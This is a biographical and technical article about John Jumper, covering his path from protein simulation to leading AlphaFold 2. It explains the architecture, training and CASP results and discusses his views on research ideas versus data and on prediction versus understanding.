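# John Jumper and the building of AlphaFold

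## The protein structure problem and Jumper's training in simulation

John Jumper is an American scientist, trained in physics and then chemistry, who led the Google DeepMind team that built AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. News of his move to the AI company Anthropic came in June 2026. Before DeepMind hired him in 2017, Jumper had spent most of a decade simulating how proteins move. He first worked with a group that built its own supercomputers for these simulations, then used ordinary processors and machine learning at the University of Chicago.

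### Proteins and what a structure costs

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty kinds. Biologists call each link in the chain a residue and the order of the links the sequence. Cells assemble the chain from instructions in DNA. It then folds into a compact shape, and the protein's function depends on that shape. Researchers who find that a protein drives a tumour's growth will struggle to design a drug against it without knowing its shape, as UChicago News' *How an 'accidental chemist' honed his approach at UChicago* points out.

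Protein structure prediction means working out a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen, a 1972 Nobel laureate, gave the main reason to think this possible. He found that a protein he had unfolded would fold back into the same shape, so the sequence must basically encode the structure. Finding that structure by trial is hopeless because a chain of 100 residues has on the order of 10⁴⁷ possible conformations, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (2024), the scientific background to that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

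The usual alternative was to measure the structure experimentally. Researchers make a large quantity of the protein, crystallize it, fire X-rays through the crystals and reconstruct the shape from the scattered beam. In *AlphaFold* (2025), an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, Jumper estimated that one structure took about a year and cost about $100,000, and he recalled doctoral theses that reported only progress toward a structure. Some proteins take longer. According to the BBVA Foundation's *John Michael Jumper*, the Dundee biochemist Dario Alessi and his laboratory spent three years on one protein, PPM1H.

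Experimenters deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that now holds about 200,000 structures. Biologists know the sequences of more than 200 million proteins, so the archive covers roughly one in a thousand of them. Jumper said in his Nobel lecture that new sequences arrive about 3,000 times faster than new structures (quoted in the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Dr. John M. Jumper*, 2025).

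### How CASP scores a prediction

For years some scientists believed they had solved the problem. They had tested their methods on structures they already knew, or adjusted them until they worked on particular proteins. *Folding into Greatness*, from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, reports that Jumper has described this as a form of self-deception. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, in 1994 to prevent it. Every two years, experimenters withhold new structures while competing teams predict them from the sequences alone. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures.

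The main score is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one as closely as they can, then calculate the percentage of residues, each represented by one carbon atom, that lie within a set distance of their true positions. They do this for several distances, typically 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and average the percentages. If 60, 80, 95 and 100 percent of residues lie within those limits, the score is (60 + 80 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 83.75.

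An older measure, the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), squares every error before averaging, so a few badly placed residues can dominate the result. For example, a prediction of 100 residues might have 95 in perfect position and a loose tail of five that is 40 ångströms out of place. When the 95 are aligned with the real structure, the RMSD is almost 9 ångströms, which suggests failure, while the GDT is 95. Researchers generally regard a GDT of about 90 as comparable with experiment, since experiments have errors too. On the hardest targets, those with no related protein of known structure to copy from, the best average GDT stayed below 40 through the 2016 contest.

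### Physics and evolution as routes to a structure

Researchers had two sources of information for predicting a protein's structure. One was the forces between atoms, which molecular dynamics uses to simulate folding. A program calculates the force on every atom, moves each one a tiny distance, and repeats until the chain has folded. In 1998 Yong Duan and Peter Kollman followed a 36-residue miniprotein for microseconds of simulated time and saw it approach its natural shape. In 2010 David Shaw and colleagues folded several small proteins correctly in simulations that reached milliseconds. The calculated forces were evidently accurate enough for small proteins, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences judged that anything larger would take too much computing to be practical. Each step covers a couple of femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating a millisecond takes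 some 500 billion steps, one after another.

Accuracy was also a problem. In *New Methods Using Rigorous Machine Learning for Coarse-Grained Protein Folding and Dynamics*, his doctoral thesis of 2017, Jumper described protein physics as many weak preferences with few hard rules. He noted that all-atom simulations still disagreed with experiment, especially for unfolded chains. The folded and unfolded states are finely balanced, so a simulation that makes one kind of bond slightly too strong can turn a whole protein into a long helix.

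The evolutionary approach predicts a protein's structure without calculating physical forces. Related organisms carry versions of the same protein, and researchers line up these sequences position by position in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA). If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may survive only if the other changes to suit it. Positions that change together are therefore probably in contact, and enough contacts determine the protein's shape. CASP introduced a category for predicting contacts in 1996, but predictions remained unreliable for two decades. One reason was that early methods could not distinguish residues that touch from residues linked only through a third. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also vary together without touching. Better statistics and neural networks raised precision above 45 percent in 2016, but roughly half of the predicted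 contacts were still false.

The thesis lists further weaknesses in the method, which needed hundreds or thousands of related sequences. Many versions of it also used so little knowledge of proteins that shuffling the order of the residues would not have changed the answer. Jumper later said in his *Acceptance speech* (2023) for the BBVA Foundation's Frontiers of Knowledge Award that the physical and evolutionary signals are each very weak, while a prediction has to be extremely accurate before an experimenter can use it.

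### From condensed matter to custom chips

Jumper studied physics and mathematics at Vanderbilt University and meant to work on particle accelerators. He told The Vanderbilt Hustler, the student newspaper, that when he asked when an accelerator experiment would start, one professor expected to have retired by then and another thought he might not be around. In 2007 a Marshall Scholarship took Jumper to Cambridge for a doctorate in theoretical condensed matter physics. He recalled in the Association of Marshall Scholars' *The Prediction Problem* that the only application of his group's work was hydrogen under high pressure at the centre of Jupiter. He left after a year with a master's degree.

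He then applied for jobs in finance. The hedge fund D. E. Shaw & Co. had no opening for him but told him about an affiliated group, D. E. Shaw Research, which used hardware of its own design to study how proteins move. Jumper worked there for three years.

The group ran the sequence of half a trillion steps on its own machines, called Anton. An ordinary supercomputer has thousands of processors, but each step of a simulation depends on the last, and the processors must exchange atomic positions before continuing, so adding more of them soon adds more waiting than computing. Anton's designers built chips around the force calculation and joined them with fast links so that a whole machine could simulate one protein quickly. Jumper worked on simulations of protein dynamics and of supercooled liquids, according to the Gairdner Foundation's *John Jumper*, and co-wrote the group's 2010 paper in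 *Science*, "Atomic-level characterization of the structural dynamics of proteins". He also created a programming language for the research. He told the *Hustler* that his mentor Kevin Bowers knew how many instructions a piece of code contained and which parts of it were slow.

What he missed was a link to anybody's next experiment, and that sent him back to university in 2011.

### Chicago and the turn to machine learning

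The Chicago chemistry department gave him two supervisors, the theorist Karl Freed and Tobin Sosnick, who worked closely with experiments. Jumper arrived knowing no chemistry and stayed a week ahead of the undergraduates he was teaching. The programme sent him to Steven Meredith's laboratory to make actual proteins. After three months he was convinced that he did not belong at the bench, but he told UChicago News that he had learned what experimenters find easy or hard, which questions they most need answered and where the uncertainty in their results comes from.

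Jumper no longer had Anton, and he has said he turned to machine learning because clever algorithms had to make up for the missing hardware. He joked on Google DeepMind's podcast that he must be the first person to enter AI through "a lack of computational capability rather than an abundance". In the opening chapter of his thesis, he argues that ordinary clusters are poor at running one long simulation but good at running hundreds of short, separate ones, which a researcher can use to train a simpler model. So he still needed a fair amount of computing, but of a kind that a university could supply. The choice carried some professional risk because, by his account, physicists at the time looked down on such statistical work as pattern matching.

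The simpler model was coarse-grained, meaning that it follows fewer particles than the real molecule has. Jumper called his program Upside. Every residue has the same backbone atoms and a side chain that differs from one amino acid to the next. Jumper, Faruk and colleagues (2018), in *Accurate calculation of side chain packing and free energy*, describe how Upside moves only three backbone atoms per residue and reduces each side chain to a single bead with up to six possible positions. In an all-atom simulation the side chains knock against each other and slow everything down. Upside avoids this by never moving the beads at all. At each step it computes one energy for the backbone that already takes every arrangement of the side chains into account:

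V̄(b) = −log Σ exp(−V(b, χ))

Here b stands for the backbone positions, the sum runs over all combinations χ of side-chain states, V is the energy of one combination, and energies are in units of thermal energy. With three states per side chain, a 100-residue protein has 3¹⁰⁰ combinations, again about 10⁴⁷. Upside therefore approximates the sum with belief propagation, which repeatedly adjusts each side chain's probabilities to fit its neighbours', usually for 10 to 20 rounds. The backbone then moves over a much smoother landscape.

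Jumper used machine learning to set the energies. In a first round, he took 6,255 chains from the PDB, held their backbones fixed and tuned the energies to make the observed side-chain positions as probable as possible. The resulting model predicted side chains almost as accurately as the standard program SCWRL4, getting the first rotation angle right 87.6 percent of the time against SCWRL4's 89.4 percent, and ran about 150 times faster. It performed poorly in simulations, where most of the test proteins drifted away from their true structures once the backbone could move.

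The second round therefore trained on motion, with a technique named contrastive divergence. For each of 456 PDB proteins the program ran two simulations of about ten minutes, one tethered to within roughly an ångström of the experimental structure and one free to wander. It then changed each parameter α a little according to the difference between them:

new α = old α + ε (⟨∂V/∂α⟩ free − ⟨∂V/∂α⟩ tethered)

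The angle brackets mean an average over a simulation, and ε sets the size of the change. If the free protein forms too many hydrogen bonds, for example, the rule weakens hydrogen bonds. It adjusts everything else at the same time, so that no one force dominates. A faster model samples more wrong shapes in its ten minutes, which improves its training. Jumper therefore argued that speed improves accuracy in this setting, whereas simulators had usually traded one for the other. He also found that letting the optimiser choose the positions of the side-chain beads raised one measure of accuracy from 48 to 60 percent, and concluded that "chemical intuition can only be a partial guide".

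### What Upside could fold

In *Trajectory-based training enables protein simulations with accurate folding and Boltzmann ensembles* (2018), Jumper, Faruk and colleagues tested the trained model on 23 proteins, starting from random unfolded chains. For all 20 proteins with fewer than 100 residues, the simulation at some point came within 5 ångströms RMSD of the true structure, and for about half of them it came within 3. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because choosing the best moment in a simulation requires knowing the true structure. A user without it would have to rely on the shape that the simulation visited most, which for several proteins was not the most accurate one. Some runs settled firmly on a wrong structure, which suggests that the model's energies were faulty. Others, such as those of ubiquitin, had not settled after three days, so the search was also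 too slow.

Upside performed about as well as other physics-based methods. On seven targets from the 2014 CASP, it was more accurate than the coarse-grained UNRES on one 76-residue protein and less accurate than the more detailed MELD on two others of similar size. Both of those methods used evolutionary information, which Upside did not, but their predictions were made blind, whereas Upside was run after the contest. All three could generally handle proteins of up to 94 residues but had difficulty with longer ones, and many proteins have several hundred.

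It was also too slow to be a routine tool for an experimenter with a list of proteins to check. The test runs used 14 linked copies of each simulation, and each copy occupied a processor core for about three days. According to the Association of Marshall Scholars, each protein took roughly a week when Jumper finished. This was very fast for a model of folding, and Sosnick's group still uses the code.

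Part of the delay came from Jumper's aim for Upside, which was to reproduce how a protein moves, unfolds and melts, as well as its final shape. He concedes in his thesis that a physically unrealistic energy function, one that sends even large proteins almost straight downhill to the right shape, might predict structures with great accuracy, and that many prediction methods already worked this way. In the last chapter, he also proposes bringing evolutionary information back in by simulating two to ten related proteins together and nudging each towards the contacts that the others form.

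Jumper submitted the thesis in March 2017 and stayed in Sosnick's laboratory for some months. DeepMind, which had started working on protein structure prediction the year before, hired him that October.

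## How Jumper's team built AlphaFold 2

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 and won with AlphaFold 1. Jumper's team then discarded most of that system and spent about two years building a replacement. AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest with a typical error smaller than the width of a carbon atom.

### AlphaFold 1 and the change of lead

AlphaFold 1 worked in two stages. A neural network used features of the MSA to estimate the likely distance between each pair of residues and the backbone's twist angles. A separate program then turned these estimates into a penalty and adjusted the chain in small steps until the penalty stopped falling. On the hardest targets, DeepMind's summed z-score was 52.8, against 36.6 for the runner-up, according to the review *Before and after AlphaFold2*. A z-score is the number of standard deviations an entry lies above the average for that target.

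Both stages had weaknesses. Jumper recalled in *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), a Machine Learning Street Talk podcast interview, that the first stage used an off-the-shelf convolutional network from computer vision, which treats a table of residue pairs like a picture and mixes each cell with its neighbours. The second stage handled the protein like a robot arm. Turning one joint swings everything beyond it, and a 300-residue protein has about 900 joints, so the program needed a great many steps.

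Jumper most likely took charge some time in 2018, once the team had finished with AlphaFold 1, though accounts differ. He has said that it was six months after he finished his doctorate, which would mean late 2017 or early 2018, soon after he arrived. The Association of Marshall Scholars puts it after AlphaFold 1's success. Its profile misdates the two contests to 2017 and 2018 instead of 2018 and 2020, but its order of events is more plausible because it fits the author lists. Andrew Senior is listed first and Jumper third on the AlphaFold 1 paper, while Jumper is listed first on the AlphaFold 2 paper.

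### Two years of rebuilding

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, pressed for what Jumper called "leaderboard-driven development". The team chose about 100 proteins that its networks had not been trained on, ran every new version on them and ranked it against all earlier versions. A trained network took minutes per protein, whereas Jumper's simulations at Chicago had taken days, so he could see every day whether an idea had helped. A team that keeps whatever raises its score on the same 100 proteins may end up with a system that suits only those. CASP provided a check against this by testing the system on unseen targets.

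In his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, Jumper (2024) described the order in which the team developed the new system. They began without evolutionary data, which AlphaFold 1 had depended on. They wanted to learn how to build physics into a network, and the restriction also forced everyone to give up code they had tuned for months. The experimental networks alternated between two kinds of layer, one that revised the network's estimate of the structure and one that moved the residues accordingly.

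Around October 2018, the team replaced the old step-by-step optimiser with a neural network, the structure module, and fed it AlphaFold 1's predicted distances. The results were about 2 GDT worse than AlphaFold 1's, but Jumper took them as strong evidence that end-to-end training would work. AlphaFold 1's network had learned only to predict distances, and training never used errors in the final structure to correct it. If a network also did the folding, training could use those errors to adjust every part of the system, including the part that processes the MSA.

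The researchers then started over on how to use evolutionary data. They hid some entries of the MSA and trained a network to fill them in. To guess a hidden residue well, the network has to learn which positions change together, so the researchers didn't need to choose a statistic to measure this. They also replaced convolution with axial attention. Attention lets each item gather information from the others, using weights that the network learns. Axial attention does this first along the rows of the MSA, which each contain the residues of one protein, and then down the columns, which each contain the same position in different organisms. The new network beat the earlier work almost at once, which Jumper attributed to operations that matched the scientific problem.

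Finally, the team joined the MSA network to the structure module and trained them together. For several months the rebuilt system was still worse than AlphaFold 1, and Jumper remembered feeling relieved the day it edged ahead. Some gains came from removing components. Six months to a year into the work, someone deleted the remaining convolutional layers without replacing them, and accuracy on unseen proteins rose. But most experiments failed. Jumper told Machine Learning Street Talk that a researcher who is wrong nine times out of ten is doing very well.

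### From sequence to coordinates

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the finished network. The network starts from a protein's sequence and looks up related sequences in several databases, including BFD, which holds 2.2 billion. It also takes in a few known structures of related proteins, called templates, where these exist.

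The network keeps two tables. The MSA representation has a row for every sequence and a column for every residue. The pair representation has a row and a column for every residue, so each cell describes the relation between two residues. Each cell in both tables holds a list of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training.

The Evoformer, a stack of 48 blocks, revises both tables. In each block, attention runs along the rows and columns of the MSA table, and the pair table influences which residues draw information from which others. The block then multiplies the numbers for positions i and j within each sequence, sums over all the sequences and adds the result to the cell for i and j in the pair table. Earlier networks had passed information from the MSA to the pairs only once, but the Evoformer passes it in both directions in every block, so an early estimate of the shape can change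 how the network processes the evolutionary evidence.

The entries in the pair table must fit together to describe a possible object. If residues A and B are 5 ångströms apart and B and C are 4, then A and C must be between 1 and 9 apart. The Evoformer therefore revises the entry for A and C using the entries for A–B and B–C, for every possible B. It does this both by multiplying the two entries and by a form of attention, which together are more accurate than either alone. The network never explicitly calculates the distance limits. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, Mohammed AlQuraishi (2021), a computational biologist who had reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper for *Nature*, drew a general lesson from this. He pointed out that many groups, including his own, had tried to impose geometric rules mathematically, whereas DeepMind had only made it easy for the right quantities to influence each other.

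Next, the structure module turns the tables into positions. It treats each residue as a rigid triangle of three backbone atoms that can move and rotate independently of its neighbours. All the triangles start at the same point, which Jumper calls a black hole, and spread out over eight rounds. The chain can break along the way, so moving one residue leaves the rest in place, which avoids the robot arm problem. Late in training, a penalty discourages broken bonds, and a conventional force field repairs any that remain at the end of a prediction. This repair does not improve the GDT, so explicit molecular physics, the subject of Jumper's earlier career, has only a cosmetic role in AlphaFold 2.

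In each round, the network passes information between residues using invariant point attention (IPA), an idea Jumper had around the time he joined DeepMind. It generates several points for each residue, at positions fixed relative to that residue's triangle. Two residues influence each other more if their points are close together. The points move with the protein, so rotating the whole molecule does not change how much the residues influence each other.

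### The loss function

A network learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. AlphaFold 2's main loss is the frame-aligned point error, or FAPE. Leaving out a constant factor, it is

FAPE = average over k and i of min( ‖Tₖ⁻¹∘xᵢ − T̂ₖ⁻¹∘x̂ᵢ‖, d )

Here xᵢ is the predicted position of atom i, and Tₖ is the frame of residue k, which consists of a rotation Rₖ and a shift tₖ. The expression Tₖ⁻¹∘xᵢ = Rₖ⁻¹(xᵢ − tₖ) gives the atom's position in that frame. Hats mark the experimental structure, and d is a cap on any single error. The loss overlays the two structures at one residue, measures the distance between each atom's predicted and experimental positions, and repeats this for every residue.

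Suppose a protein has two equal halves joined by a hinge, and the network predicts both halves perfectly but bends the hinge wrongly. Seen from a residue in either half, the atoms in that half have zero error, and each atom in the other half counts as an error of at most d. Half of all the terms are therefore zero, so the loss rewards the network for predicting each half correctly. FAPE also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image, which a loss based only on distances between atoms cannot do, because those distances are the same in both.

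### Recycling and training

After its first pass, the network runs three more times, each time taking its previous output as extra input. Jumper explained this recycling partly as a way to get more layers when the processor had no memory left for them. To see how the predicted structure developed, the team trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks and obtained 192 intermediate structures over the four passes. The prediction for the bacterial transporter LmrP had nearly its final shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the COVID-19 virus, the network rearranged the structure several times and needed almost its full depth.

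The team trained AlphaFold 2 on PDB structures released up to the end of April 2018, cut at random into stretches of 256 residues and later 384. Training took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's machine-learning chips. Throughout training, the network also filled in hidden MSA entries as a side task.

The PDB is small by machine-learning standards, so the researchers added training examples through self-distillation. They trained one network, used it to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences of unknown structure, and kept the high-confidence predictions. Then they trained a new network from scratch, drawing three-quarters of its examples from these predictions and the rest from the PDB. For the predicted examples, they gave the new network only part of the MSA so that it could not simply repeat the first network's answer. They reported that self-distillation improved accuracy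 considerably.

### Confidence measures

AlphaFold 2 estimates its own error so that biologists who have no experimental structure can judge which parts of a prediction to trust. For each residue, it predicts how well the distances to nearby residues will match the experiment, on a scale from 0 to 100. This score is called the pLDDT. On 10,795 chains newer than the training data, the average pLDDT and the true score had a correlation of 0.76. The pLDDT is therefore a useful guide, though some confident predictions will still be wrong.

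The pLDDT is a local measure, so it cannot show whether two well-predicted halves of a protein are correctly positioned relative to each other. The PAE addresses this by estimating, for every pair of residues, the error in the second residue's position when the predicted and true structures are aligned at the first. With the faulty hinge described above, an accurate PAE would be low within each half and high between them. After CASP14, the team briefly retrained its models to predict these pairwise errors. An overall score derived from the predictions, the pTM, had a correlation of 0.85 with the true value.

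### The result at CASP14

CASP14 ran from May to July 2020. Across 87 protein domains (compact units that assessors score separately), AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, and the next best method's was 2.8. With all atoms included, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms. These figures are root-mean-square deviations over the best-placed 95 percent of residues. In the official ranking, which sums z-scores, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0, more than two and a half times the 92.1 of the second-placed group, led by the biochemist David Baker, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a review that covers prediction methods. In 2018 DeepMind's score had been less than 50 percent higher than the runner-up's.

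AlphaFold 2 remained accurate outside the contest. On 3,144 newly released protein chains with no close relative in the training data, its median error was 1.46 ångströms. This error was measured over whole chains, so misplaced domains counted against a prediction. AlphaFold 2 also correctly packed the domains of a protein with 2,180 residues.

Jumper and colleagues report two main weaknesses. Accuracy fell sharply when the MSA had fewer than about 30 sequences. Adding sequences beyond about 100 helped little, whereas older contact methods had needed far more sequences. The system was also much weaker on proteins whose shape comes mostly from contact with different proteins in a larger complex, since it took only one chain as input.

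### Which parts mattered

In the Nobel lecture, Jumper asked which parts of AlphaFold 2 had mattered and answered, "All of it". That claim can be checked against the ablations in the 2021 paper. The team removed one component at a time, retrained the network and compared it with the average of three intact copies, on the CASP14 domains and on 2,261 other chains. Jumper later gave approximate figures for some of these ablations in the podcast interview. In a separate test, the team left the trained models unchanged and removed only databases that supplied related sequences.

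| What the team removed | Cost in GDT | Source |
|---|---|---|
| IPA | 2 to 2.5 | Machine Learning Street Talk |
| The raw MSA, leaving statistics on pairs of positions | 1 to 2 | Machine Learning Street Talk |
| IPA and recycling together | 12 to 15 | Machine Learning Street Talk |
| The BFD database | 0.4 | Jumper and colleagues |
| The MGnify database | 0.7 | Jumper and colleagues |
| Both databases | 6.1 | Jumper and colleagues |

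AlphaFold 2 was about 30 GDT better than AlphaFold 1, and even the largest removal in the table took away only half of that gain. This counts against any explanation based on a single idea. After CASP14, many researchers credited the geometric symmetry that IPA respects, which was a fashionable subject at the time. Jumper was surprised that they kept doing so after the paper had shown how little removing it reduced accuracy. AlQuraishi called the same result shocking. Jumper thought that defining a frame for each residue, which made FAPE possible, had probably mattered more.

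The table also shows why small losses can mislead. Removing BFD and MGnify separately lowered accuracy by a total of 1.1 GDT, but removing both together lowered it by 6.1, since either database can usually supply the sequences that the other lacks. Jumper gave a similar explanation for IPA and recycling. He said the team had solved most problems in two ways because that worked better than one, and that a network that loses both solutions does badly. AlQuraishi went further and argued that recycling could also be removed with almost no loss of accuracy as long as IPA stayed. A reader objected in the comments that the paper's chart shows a considerable drop, and the paper says recycling makes a marked contribution. The evidence that IPA is dispensable is therefore stronger than the evidence that recycling is.

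Without the raw MSA, the network still received statistics calculated from the same sequences, so the small drop in accuracy does not show that evolutionary information is unimportant. The drop in accuracy when there are too few sequences is a better measure of how much the network depends on them. None of the ablations removed the whole Evoformer, to which Jumper attributes over 90 percent of both the computation and the accuracy.

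"All of it" is thus a fair answer if it means that the advance came from many improvements together, but too strong if it means that every part was necessary. Several items on Jumper's list, such as the way the team set the network's initial weights, have no ablation of their own in the paper's chart. He put it more precisely on the podcast when he said, in baseball terms, that the team had hit eighteen doubles rather than one or two home runs. The team later used the ablations to decide what to simplify in AlphaFold 3.

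### Who did what

The paper has 34 authors. In its supplement, Jumper and colleagues mark 19 of them as equal contributors. That list begins with Jumper, Richard Evans, Alexander Pritzel, Tim Green, Michael Figurnov, Olaf Ronneberger and Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool, and ends with Hassabis. Jumper and Hassabis are the corresponding authors and, according to the statement of contributions, led the research.

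According to the same statement, Hassabis, Evans, Senior and Koray Kavukcuoglu conceived the AlphaFold project, which began before Jumper arrived, and Jumper, Evans and Senior came up with the end-to-end approach. Thirteen people, including Jumper, Evans, Pritzel, Figurnov and Ronneberger, developed the network and its training. Green led the technical platform, and Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University built BFD. Pushmeet Kohli, who headed DeepMind's science research, helped manage the project with Hassabis and three others, and gave technical advice.

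## Jumper's views on research ideas, prediction and understanding

In talks and interviews since the Nobel Prize, Jumper has argued that research ideas mattered more to AlphaFold 2 than data or computing power did, that scientists can rely on a good predictor without understanding how it works, and that AlphaFold speeds up biology without replacing experiments.

### Were the ideas worth a hundredfold more data?

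In June 2025 Jumper said at Y Combinator's AI Startup School that people talk too much about data and computing and not enough about research. In the talk, *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, he said that every group had the same public structures and that a university could have afforded the final training run. To show how much the research contributed, he cited an experiment from AlQuraishi's laboratory in which AlphaFold 2's design, trained on 1 percent of the data, matched or beat AlphaFold 1, so the ideas helped as much as having a hundred times more data.

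Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) reported the experiment in *OpenFold*. They rebuilt AlphaFold 2 in a form anyone could train, because DeepMind had not released its training code, and then trained it from scratch on random subsets of the PDB. They left out self-distillation so that no knowledge from the full archive could leak in. They measured accuracy by lDDT, the quantity that pLDDT estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.83 when trained on the full set of about 132,000 protein chains and 0.81 when trained on 10,000. With only 1,000 chains it scored 0.64, still above AlphaFold 1's median of 0.62 at the 2018 CASP.

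Jumper called this a very clean result, but the two scores come from different proteins. OpenFold's come from CAMEO, an ongoing test on newly released structures that tends to be easier than CASP. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *SimpleFold* that AlphaFold 2 scores 0.89 on one CAMEO set and 0.86 on CASP14 proteins, while another program, ESMFold, drops from 0.87 to 0.73. Even the smaller drop would put the 1,000-chain model slightly below AlphaFold 1, though the 10,000-chain model would stay ahead after either. The evidence for a thirteenfold gain is therefore solid, but the evidence for a hundredfold gain is only suggestive.

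"Data" here also means only structures. The small models still received full MSAs, which Ahdritz and colleagues point out carry a great deal of structural information. They caution that nobody has shown the design to work on problems that lack such an evolutionary record. A founder in Jumper's audience with a small dataset and nothing like an MSA therefore can't assume that a better design would make up for as much missing data.

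Jumper warned against judging AlphaFold's computing needs by the final run, because most of the computing went into testing ideas that failed. DeepMind's computers therefore helped the team find its ideas. OpenFold has reduced the computing that others need for that search. It reached about 90 percent of its final accuracy in 1,500 of its 50,000 processor-hours, so a laboratory can test a design change without completing a full run.

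### The dispute over the bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that general methods which use more computation beat methods built on human knowledge in the long run. He called this the bitter lesson. Jumper told Machine Learning Street Talk that he doesn't love it "as people try and apply it" and that AlphaFold 2 is its opposite. He explained that data are finite, so his team had to build in knowledge to get more out of each structure. He added that developers of language models have now found that the internet is finite too.

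Jumper doesn't want researchers to build everything they know into a network. His team never gave the network the distance between neighbouring residues, because every training example would make that obvious. They mostly changed which parts of the network exchanged information, and how. He also told the Y Combinator audience that accuracy would have stayed about the same if they had only replaced the older convolutional networks with a transformer, the general-purpose design behind chatbots.

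But Sutton's claim is about the long run, so a victory in 2020 cannot refute it. A better test is whether plainer networks catch up later, and DeepMind's next system moved partway toward a plainer design. AlphaFold 3, announced in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs, many of which have no evolutionary record. Jumper's team had also noticed from AlphaFold 2's intermediate structures that it seemed to use the MSA mainly in its first few layers and spent the rest refining geometry. They therefore limited MSA processing to a few early layers, followed by a simpler stack called the Pairformer. Accuracy rose, even for complexes made only of proteins.

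They also replaced the structure module with a diffusion module. In training, the team adds random errors to the atoms' positions and the network learns to remove them. To make a prediction, the network starts from random positions and corrects them in steps. This works on atoms of any kind, whereas AlphaFold 2's frames suited only protein backbones.

Jumper objects when people explain AlphaFold 3's success by calling it a diffusion model. An image generator can start with coloured blobs and determine late in the process what they will become, but a diffusion model given a noisy pair of proteins must determine immediately how the two sit relative to each other. This is the hardest part of the problem, and the part AlphaFold 2 solved last. He thinks the large network that runs once, before the diffusion module, mostly determines this arrangement, and diffusion fills in the details. That network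 still has a pair table and the triangle updates that make the table's entries fit together, so AlphaFold 3 is still highly specialised, though more general than AlphaFold 2.

SimpleFold, which Wang and colleagues built at Apple, is a stricter test because it has no MSA, no pair table and no triangle updates. It consists of standard transformer blocks and learns by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The training examples are blends of a real structure and noise:

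xₜ = t x + (1 − t) ε

Here x stands for the true atomic positions, ε for random ones, and t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished structure). Given xₜ, t and the sequence, the network learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the structure. To fold a new protein, it starts from noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps. A second loss term penalises errors in the distances between nearby atoms. The network's design does not enforce rotational symmetry, so the researchers rotate the training structures at random.

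SimpleFold uses ESM2, a language model trained on protein sequences, instead of an MSA. ESMFold also uses ESM2 but keeps specialised blocks like AlphaFold 2's. The average GDT scores below are from Wang and colleagues.

| Model | Evolutionary input | Specialised blocks | CAMEO | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | MSA | Yes | 84.4 | 78.3 |
| ESMFold | Protein language model | Yes | 82.6 | 62.2 |
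| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | Protein language model | No | 80.2 | 63.9 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | Protein language model | No | 74.6 | 51.3 |

SimpleFold trails AlphaFold 2 by 14 GDT on the harder set. ESMFold, which also lacks an MSA, trails by even more despite its specialised blocks. Most of SimpleFold's gap therefore probably comes from the missing MSA and not from its plain design, which gives some support to Sutton's view over Jumper's. Size alone seems unlikely to close the gap. SimpleFold's version with 1.6 billion parameters scored 63.0, and nearly doubling the parameters while quadrupling the data added only 0.9.

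SimpleFold's training data support Jumper's view. The largest model was trained on about 8.7 million structures, of which about 160,000 came from experiments and the rest were predicted by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. When Wang and colleagues trained a mid-sized version on the PDB alone and then added predicted structures in stages, accuracy tended to rise with each addition. SimpleFold thus shows that a plain network can learn from the predictions of specialised networks, but not that it could have learned the same things from the experimental structures available in 2020, which is the situation Jumper was describing.

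### Prediction, control and understanding

Jumper distinguishes prediction, control and understanding as three things a scientist might want from a model. Prediction means saying in advance what a measurement will show, and control means making the measurement come out as one chooses. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that understanding is prediction with a human in the loop, made from a set of facts small enough to fit on an index card and pass to someone else. In his view, AlphaFold predicts and helps with control, but people still have to derive the understanding.

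Jumper gave a good example of control in his Y Combinator talk. A laboratory at MIT wanted to redirect a "molecular syringe", a protein machine that attaches to a cell and injects a protein into it. The researchers tried more than a hundred approaches without knowing the machine's structure, then ran AlphaFold. Jumper didn't think the prediction was especially good, but it showed leg-like parts that looked as if they gripped the cell. The researchers replaced these with a designed protein and could then deliver proteins to chosen cells in a mouse's brain.

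Jumper thinks trust in an AI system should come from measured reliability, through blind tests and confidence measures. He told the Google DeepMind podcast that requiring scientists to fully understand a system before they use it is "kind of a weird demand", because experimental science has never met it. Early crystallographers did not know whether a protein packed into a crystal kept the shape it had in liquid. They used the structures anyway, and later experiments showed that it mostly did. Biologists ran their own blind tests when DeepMind put its predictions online. Some found a close match to a structure they had solved but not yet published, and asked how DeepMind had got hold of it.

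Jumper does see a use for looking inside the network, since that is how his team found what to simplify in AlphaFold 3, and he would like to know why AlphaFold generalises so widely. It has evidently not learned the process of folding. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (2022) tested whether AlphaFold 2's path to a structure reveals a protein's folding kinetics, and the answers were right only 61 percent of the time. Biologists still need other methods to find out how a protein chain folds.

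### From a predicted shape to a mechanism

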